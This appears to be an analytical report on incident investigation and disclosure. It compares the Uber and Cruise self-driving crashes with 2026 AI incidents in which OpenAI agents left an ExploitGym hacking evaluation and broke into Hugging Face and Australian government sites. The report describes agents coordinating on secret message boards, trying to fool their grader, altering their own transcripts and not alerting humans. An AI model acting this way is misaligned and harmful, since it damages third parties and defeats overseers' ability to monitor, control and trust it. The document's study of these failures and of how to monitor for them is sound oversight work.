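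Uber's changes after the crash addressed many problems that an account confined to the operator would have missed. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the classification changed, and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to make a collision less severe, and worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking system switched on. It put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and created a safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Uber's engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

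Uber resumed testing in December 2018, eleven months before the final report. Investigators had told the company about safety problems as they found them, but other developers and their regulators needed the published findings. When the NTSB finished its work, any company could still test in Arizona as Uber had. Sending safety plans to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, was voluntary. Only 16 developers had done so, although California alone had issued 62 testing permits. The NTSB recommended making the plans compulsory.

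### What happened in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco walked onto a pedestrian crossing against the signal and stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of a Cruise robotaxi with no one inside, and then fled.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed Quinn Emanuel's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, and attached a redacted copy of Exponent's report.

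The robotaxi hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour, 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Exponent traced this second movement to an error in the software that works out where a collision has occurred. The software relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the woman was lying in the road and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. It placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the edge of the road after a side impact.

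The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop. The car finally stopped because the software, which never identified the person underneath, treated a mismatch in the speed of the wheels as a fault.

Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. The evidence mostly suggests that the Nissan's driver was responsible for what happened before the Cruise car first stopped. Cruise's account to the press left out the dragging, which revealed the fault in its software.

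### What Cruise knew and what it told reporters

Cruise was trying to correct another partial disclosure. The San Francisco Fire Department had announced that rescuers found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, without mentioning the Nissan, and early news stories blamed the robotaxi. Soon after the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting her first. It made a slowed-down version for reporters that ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Shortly after midnight its press team, not yet knowing that this was false, drafted a note saying that the robotaxi "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact.

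Some of the evidence was already available. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi stopped, and his photographs were in Cruise's database by 2:23 a.m. One of the remote assistance staff in Arizona, who connect to a car after a collision, may also have seen the car pulling over, according to a colleague's notes from the following week. Quinn Emanuel could not interview these workers, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

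At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, warned in an online channel with 77 members that the car had moved after the collision and that he believed the woman was underneath it at the time. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the movement was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging in one of its nine camera views.

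Senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m., considered correcting the public statement, and decided against it. One participant recalled the argument that Cruise would lose credibility by editing a statement it had already agreed on, and the head of communications did not want to prompt another round of news coverage. The press team kept telling reporters until the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published the claim.

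There were decent reasons not to release the full video. Interviewees recalled that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wanted to avoid showing the woman's traumatic injuries. But Cruise could have described the dragging in one sentence. The public first heard of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes quoted a local politician. Forbes had asked Cruise about it the day before, and Cruise had decided not to answer.

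### What each authority learned, and when

Cruise briefed the authorities on 3 October. Those who depended on its briefings came away with very different amounts of information.

| Audience | What it received on 3 October | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video over a poor connection, with no mention of the dragging | It asked for nothing more |
| NHTSA | An interrupted video at 10:30 a.m., with no mention of the dragging, then the full video at 1:40 p.m. | Cruise's written reports omitted the dragging until 3 November |
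| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video at 11:30 a.m. that ended at the first stop, according to the DMV, or the full video with interruptions, according to most Cruise staff present | Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October |
| CPUC | A telephone call with no mention of the dragging. The two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October, with a written account that left out the dragging |
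| City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video at 3:30 p.m., played several times, with answers to questions | None needed |

Cruise planned to play the video at these meetings without explaining it and wait for questions. At the NHTSA meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing. At least two colleagues recalled that he also paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA had asked beforehand how the car had moved "following impact", and at a preparatory session Cruise's deputy general counsel had called this the biggest issue, but nobody from Cruise brought it up during the meeting.

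Only the city agencies saw the video without interruptions. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and Cruise confirmed that it had. Showing the video could therefore reveal the second movement, but only if the connection was good and an official noticed it.

Some written messages had the same gap. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise had told some regulators only that the car stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents seen by Bloomberg News. An AI company could make a similar mistake by handing investigators thousands of transcripts without pointing out the ones that worried its own staff.

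### The suspension and the recall

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff had asked whether the company should take its cars off the road until it fixed the problem. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify it. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", much as FAA officials had called the Lion Air crash a one-off. It was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, so the circumstances were clearly rare. But every car in the fleet could make the same error if it hit someone lying low in front of it, and the person underneath could be terribly injured.

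The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had failed to disclose the movement. Within days Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere.

In early November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded to collisions. According to the recall notice, the new version would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise's cars had carried the fault on public roads for about three weeks after its engineers first asked whether to ground them. NHTSA had the full video for nearly all of that time and opened an investigation on 16 October, so Cruise's silence was not the only reason for the delay.

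In December Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left the company.

### Motives and the finding on intent

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The lawyers described leaders so determined to prove that the Nissan had caused the crash that they neglected everything else. One executive wrote that Cruise was "under siege". The lawyers also blamed an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and said that nobody was in overall charge. Some of the people who briefed officials had not seen the full video.

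The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and had discussed the dragging with the city agencies, so it could hardly have expected to hide it from the DMV. Colleagues did recall that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging, but the lawyers said this relief did not prove an earlier plan to conceal it.

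Cruise and GM paid for this investigation, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators. In a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith (2024) points out that the lawyers also quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. This omission matters because Cruise added the dragging to its written reports only after GM urged it to.

Cruise later admitted, in a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report had described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. Companies sometimes accept such agreements to avoid a trial, so the admission does not establish what each employee intended. But it makes Quinn Emanuel's finding harder to rely on, at least for the written reports.

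Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. It also paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and settled with the CPUC for $112,500, after first offering $75,000. These sums were small compared with the cost of stopping the service.

### NHTSA's standing order on crash reports

Cruise filed the false report under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021, which legally obliges companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. When Cruise's car hit the woman, the order covered any crash that caused injury or property damage if the automated system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds. Companies had to file a first report within a day and updates after 10 and 30 days. Each report had to include a written description of events before, during and after the crash.

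Cruise had a paralegal draft the one-day report, and he said he did not know about the dragging. Colleagues edited his draft, changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but none of them pointed out that it left out the dragging. Cruise's rules required approval from the deputy general counsel, who had discussed the dragging that same morning. Some staff later said they thought the description only had to cover the collision itself, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to include what happened afterwards.

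For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates, including on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, meaning only that he had no news of her health. The paralegal took this as an answer to the whole question and told NHTSA that nothing had changed. Cruise did not require anyone to check the paralegal's decision. After GM intervened and the chief legal officer insisted on a complete account, Cruise finally disclosed in the third report that the car had pulled the woman forward.

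This procedure could have produced the same omission even if everyone involved was honest. Cruise's filing includes Quinn Emanuel's recommendation that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every report, and that Cruise amend its reports as it learns more.

An NHTSA amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and excused them from reporting crashes that caused only minor property damage. A longer deadline lets a company check its facts, and fewer trivial reports leave more time for the serious ones. The longer deadline would not have helped in Cruise's case, because staff knew about the dragging within hours and still left it out of a report eight days later.

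The public often receives less information than NHTSA does. Companies can claim that the written description of a crash is confidential business information, along with the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. NHTSA then removes these details from the data it publishes. Companies worry that competitors could use them to work out how well each version performs and where it fails. But without the description, a reader might learn only that an automated car hit a pedestrian at about 19 miles per hour, and could not tell whether the car then stayed where it was.

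Exponent's report on the San Francisco crash shows that a company can redact more narrowly. The public copy omits the hardware and software versions and the titles of several technical tables, but readers can still learn that the software mistook a frontal collision for a side impact and that a map error contributed to the car moving again.

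## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident involved about 1,200 AI agents over several days, whereas the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco each involved one self-driving car and a few seconds of driving. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, so nobody could read them all. The incident led METR to call for outside investigations.

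The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, or "flag", which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure the most its models could do. According to METR, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

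### What OpenAI's staff had seen

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to agents in an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | The responders |
| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | The leaders of OpenAI's incident response, who do not know about the message board |
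| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

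After the outage, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service and blocked the weakness they had found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. This was single-loop learning, because staff corrected the error and then ran the same kind of test in much the same environment.

The leaders who handled the outage might have decided differently if they had known what their colleagues knew. One team had seen the message board in May, and the 27 June responders had also seen it. Similarly, an engineer's warning at Babcock & Wilcox stayed inside the company because nobody was responsible for acting on it.

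OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or who approved the restart in July. If the staff lacked information, OpenAI needs better communication between teams, but that will not help if they had the information and lacked the authority to stop an expensive experiment.

OpenAI published two descriptions of these missed chances on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have". The summary is more useful on this point because in it OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

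OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the events of 27 June better than extra monitoring would, because the monitoring worked that day. Whether the rule would have stopped the run depends on how severe OpenAI would have considered the alert.

On 29 September the New York Times reported on unheeded staff warnings and the disputed dismissals of investigators. A dated list of warnings, showing who received each one and what they decided, would help outsiders judge such reports. In August OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so it could publish the list with the results of that review.

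### Two companies with part of the evidence each

Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and listed the company's repairs, but the company did not know which model had powered the agents. It could reconstruct what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. However, it had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning, so it could not tell whether they were a criminal's tool or part of a test that had gone wrong.

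Readers of the notice would naturally have assumed that a deliberate attacker was responsible. This mistake made little difference to other platforms that process files from strangers, because the same defences work whether or not an attack is deliberate. But the notice gave AI developers no reason to check their own evaluations.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity in their own systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that it had already done so. Hugging Face's records of the attack also included the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

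Each company needed the other's evidence to make sense of its own. If they had compared evidence on 17 July, OpenAI might have stopped the test sooner. Its agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, dates the companies' first contact to around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had brought in the FBI. OpenAI's account gives a different date only because it counts the customer enquiry as contact.

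### The account of 21 July

OpenAI (2026) announced its role in a post it called preliminary. It said that its models had escaped a "highly isolated" environment and had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. The post did not mention the observations of late May, the alert of 27 June or the outage.

The agents did find a flaw nobody knew about, but less than four weeks earlier, agents had also taken control of part of the same environment, and OpenAI had restarted the tests after repairing it. Someone who read only the July post would conclude that the environment had been sound apart from the unknown flaw. A company relying on that post would look for unknown flaws in its own software, but if it knew about the earlier events, it would also ask who could stop a test and whether that person heard about alerts. Published sources do not establish whether the people who wrote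 the post knew about the earlier signs.

Other companies soon asked OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still under way. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences.

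Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on 27 July, and OpenAI published a short update the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two. OpenAI executives first described the earlier months publicly on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026).

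OpenAI had good reasons to hold back some of this. Its staff were still working out what had happened, and the makers of the affected software needed time to fix the flaws before anyone described them. But OpenAI could have written, without revealing any flaws, that staff had seen agents get onto the internet in May.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research for an outside investigation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and each visit changed their account.

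They began with about 80 transcripts and an incomplete copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them roughly 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day of the visit, the board's full contents. In their draft of 1 August they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the evidence was.

Two days later they proposed a broader set of records, but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI preferred to continue because assembling the full records would take much longer, and it invited them back to ask about the transcripts.

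| Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | How much they covered |
|---|---|---|
| About 80 | A selection by OpenAI | Unknown |
| About 285 | A search for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face | Roughly 25 to 30 per cent of messages about the attack |
| About 1,300 | The earlier transcripts, plus those from 7 to 13 July that a simple search linked to the main message board | A little over 90 per cent of activity on the board |

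On their second visit, the researchers used the message board, a separate record, to measure how much was missing from the set of 285 transcripts. If an agent posted a message, its transcript should contain the action that posted it. The researchers drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had AI models search the transcripts for the agent that posted each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the search identified the agent for only three of those.

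OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test on 2,000 random messages. About 300 of these were clearly about the attack, and OpenAI traced 25 per cent of those 300. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because a search can miss matches.

In a sample of only 15 messages, three is 20 per cent, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent. The sample was still large enough to show that something was badly wrong, because if the transcripts had covered 90 per cent of the attack messages, the chance of tracing six or fewer out of 15 would have been about 3 in a million. OpenAI's larger sample narrowed the margin of error to about 5 percentage points either way.

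The gap arose because OpenAI had picked transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which can miss an agent that hands out work or studies a different problem. For the third visit, OpenAI looked for any agent that had used the main board in the relevant week, a much simpler rule close to one the researchers had proposed. When the researchers repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. Parts of some transcripts were still missing.

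Other investigators could use the same test whenever they have two records of the same events. For example, a company might give them its agents' transcripts and the logs of a server the agents used. If the server recorded 1,000 requests and the transcripts account for only 300, the investigators need more transcripts before they count the agents' motives.

### What the fuller evidence changed

After the second visit, the researchers still did not know how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. They had seen the word "PHASEONE" on the board and assumed it was a stage in some project. On the third visit, they learned that an agent had given itself that name and a later agent had adopted it.

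The later agent had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random had received work that originated with it. Agents also persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that might help the rest.

This affects how a developer should monitor its agents. A monitor that reads one transcript at a time may see an agent carrying out a small, harmless-looking job for another agent. To detect the job's purpose, it would need to trace the assignment back to its source.

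Near-complete evidence also let the researchers say how common a behaviour was. In its summary, OpenAI quoted agents that recognised the hacking as unethical and refused to join in, but METR reported that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. A scan of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Someone who read only the quotations could easily overestimate how much the agents' scruples had restrained them.

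On the third visit, the researchers also found that agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts under study, about 7 per cent of the total, so that the record no longer matched what had happened. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The alterations they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones, which would be hard to detect.

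OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, which OpenAI had supplied. Both could be accurate if the graders and monitors use a different log, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

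The METR findings point towards keeping a second record that agents cannot reach, although another developer reading OpenAI's statement might decide that ordinary transcripts are safe to rely on after an incident. The message board could not fully serve as a second record because agents had gained enough control to delete or edit messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had done so extensively, but they could not be sure.

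### Did the agents want the answers?

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test, but by late August it was clear that most of them had not needed to do so.

Within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, and they could have passed by submitting it. However, they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. They therefore searched for information about how the grader worked and for ways to fool it, hoping to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI noted that none of this could have improved their scores.

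The researchers looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They found that 97 showed an interest in the grader, and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. About 60 per cent were mainly after the grader, and about 30 per cent were mainly after solutions or transcripts. An AI model sorted the motives, and the researchers did not have time to check its work carefully. Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to what produced an action, though the gap between the two main motives is wide.

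OpenAI's July account was therefore true of many agents but left out the more common motive. Its technical report of 26 August still described the agents as cheating "by finding the solutions online". The summary stated that most of them already had the flag, but anyone who read only the longer document could still believe the July explanation.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If agents are stealing answers, a developer can write new questions, keep the solutions off the internet and secure the systems that store them. Those measures would have done little here, because the agents could work out the flags themselves.

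If agents are trying to satisfy a grader, the developer has to keep the grader and its records out of their reach. It should also remove unsolvable tasks and reward agents for reporting a broken task and stopping. Cutting off internet access helps even if agents have some other aim, but agents trying to satisfy the grader would be just as inclined to deceive it inside the test environment.

OpenAI's figures show that the unsolvable tasks mattered a great deal. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This plan fits the later explanation much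 better than the earlier one.

### What stayed outside the investigation

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the review would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they had missed nothing critical.

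| Left out or withheld | OpenAI's reason, or the terms agreed | What the researchers could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Events before 26 June and after 13 July | The period ran from the first time a model gained administrator access to the last serious attack on Hugging Face | Whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern |
| The behaviour's origin in training | Outside the agreed questions | Which training rewarded it, and how to correct it |
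| Safeguards, OpenAI's response and its planned repairs | Outside the agreed questions | Why the safeguards failed and whether the repairs will work |
| The main research model | OpenAI had locked it away and said that its own researchers could not use it either | Whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances |
| Most of the reasoning text | Intellectual property | Nothing, since they read it, but the public has to rely on paraphrases |

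The researchers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 and paraphrase others. It also removed some quantities, as well as details of how it had trained and used the main model. These are plausible trade secrets, and the published report marks many of the omissions.

Restricting access to the model also made sense, since copies of it had just broken into another company, but it ruled out the most informative experiment. In a properly sealed environment, investigators could have given the model tasks it was able to solve, or told it truthfully how the grader worked, and seen whether it still tried to get out. METR had proposed tests of this kind in July.

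OpenAI did investigate the training itself, and reported that several kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious during a training run that contributed to the main model. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the hidden original and copied it. The agent received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. If OpenAI is right, a faulty environment and a tendency learned in training both caused the incident, whereas the earlier worked example treated them as alternative causes.

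Several OpenAI staff told the researchers that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, though nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this. Their account makes it harder to accept OpenAI's description of the incident as an "outlier scenario", although the scale of the attack on Hugging Face may well have been exceptional.

### OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's post-mortem

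Hugging Face published its post-mortem two weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI published its own after just over six weeks. The longer delay was partly justified because Hugging Face had to explain what an intruder had done in its own systems, while OpenAI had to search through months of training as well. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. More than two fifths took place on 11 July. Operators of similar platforms can compare such a timeline with their own alarms to estimate when they would have noticed the intrusion.

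Hugging Face had also been fairly open about its weaknesses in its first notice. It named the part of its system that had let the agents in, and said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week". The agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, so the wording suggests that its weekend cover had been too thin.

OpenAI's 37-page report covers much more. It traces the agents' behaviour back to April, describes the environment, and explains which safeguards were off. Of the eight items an incident report should contain, it is weakest on human decisions. It states that staff gave certain advice and that evaluations resumed, but not what the staff considered or what would have been lost by stopping.

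OpenAI also tested some of its remedies and found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, much as Uber's engineers tested their new software on a crash they already understood. The next group of agents may misbehave in a new way, and somebody still has to act on the alerts.

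A platform operator could learn a lot from Hugging Face's account alone. An AI developer would need OpenAI's report to learn about the warnings and the training, and METR's to learn about the agents' aims. No single document contained enough information to trace the break-in back to the conditions behind it.

### How independent was the investigation?

METR praised OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI let the researchers read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered questions during a very busy period and sharply raised the limits on how much text they could analyse. When the researchers' sampling test revealed a gap, OpenAI confirmed it with a larger test and supplied most of what was missing. If OpenAI had only wanted a favourable report, it could have published in early August and merely listed the gap as a limitation.

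Critics who deny that the investigation was independent can also cite plenty of evidence. OpenAI chose the dates, added one of the seven questions, supplied all the data and could remove any non-public information. It commented on drafts, and the researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

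The researchers relied on AI models for most of the transcript reading, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. When the researchers had a second copy of the model check the summary, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

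METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in after the next incident. They wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their findings and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note in the text.

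The researchers published the altered transcripts and the more common motive, both of which fit poorly with parts of OpenAI's technical report, so it seems fair to treat their conclusions about the agents' behaviour as independent. They had much less independence in deciding what to investigate, and they did not examine the decisions of OpenAI's managers.

The NTSB relies on manufacturers' engineers too, but it chooses its own questions and has a legal right to investigate, so its future access does not depend on Boeing's goodwill.

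## Other disclosures of 2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of its older training runs and tests. In August it found that its agents had also entered Australian government websites. Anthropic reviewed its logs that summer and found that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. These incidents were smaller than the Hugging Face attack, but there are enough of them to compare how long companies take to disclose incidents and what they leave out.

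### Four dates

Outsiders need to know when an incident happened, when the company detected it, when it told those affected, and when the public heard. A long wait before detection suggests weak monitoring. If the company then takes a long time to tell those affected, usually somebody decided to wait or nobody was responsible for deciding. Some delay before the public hears can be sensible, because announcing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers.

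| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Company detected it | Those affected heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| OpenAI: three other Australian agencies | June | Mid-August | 10, 18 and 24 September | 28 September |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Over about two months | OpenAI did not say | Unclear | 4 September |
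| Google: Gemini in three companies' systems | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Unclear | About two months later | October |
| Anthropic: the fourth break-in it found | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the Medicare portal 83 days after the portal was breached, counting in Australian time. The company took up to 54 days to notice the breach, and its security team had a written record of it for the other 29. Faster log searches could have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner, but it also needed someone responsible for telling Australia once the breach was found.

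Anthropic's delay was mostly in detection. It took about seven months to find the January break-in, then notified those affected and published within about 40 days. Both companies made announcements in September, so the announcement dates alone do not distinguish their problems.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an internal model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model lacked the safety measures of OpenAI's public products. In *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the model broke into the Medicare statistics service and took internal files because it could not find the figure. OpenAI said it took no records about individual patients.

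The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff check it once a day, and they opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard about it nine days after the email.

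OpenAI had a more direct route to the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post citing the Guardian, says the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

OpenAI's email accurately described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and OpenAI also disclosed that its model had read internal files. But an agency told about a flaw has to check and repair it. If it learns that someone has already used the flaw, it must also preserve its logs, find out what the intruder took and warn ministers. On 14 September the agency's head of information security was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

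OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Stanciuc later reported that the model had taken login credentials from the Medicare system. The two statements may refer to different files, or OpenAI may have learned more in between. If Stanciuc's report is right, an agency that relied on the email could have left stolen credentials in use.

Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach in New York and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised on 28 September. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) sets out when the company became aware of the breach, what had happened and what it was changing, and is much closer to a useful incident report than the email was. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to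 rebuild trust* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had botched its handling of the incident.

The other three agencies were the Victorian health department, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. OpenAI told the health department on the same day as Services Australia, but the bureau waited another eight days and the institute another 14. The agent had tried the institute before it turned to Medicare. What it downloaded from the institute appears to have been public already, which may explain why OpenAI treated the case as less urgent. But the institute could have used an earlier warning to check its defences, whether or not the agent had got anything valuable.

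The government caused some of the delay in telling the public. Information Age found messages in which government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

### The German wiki

For roughly two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German website, as a message board to share tips on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

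Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Executives could have done so without involving the lawyers, but the anonymous accounts do not prove that they did.

In its public statement, OpenAI did not give the date it learned of the incident. It said it considered the case similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes OpenAI's admission that it was "past time" to define one.

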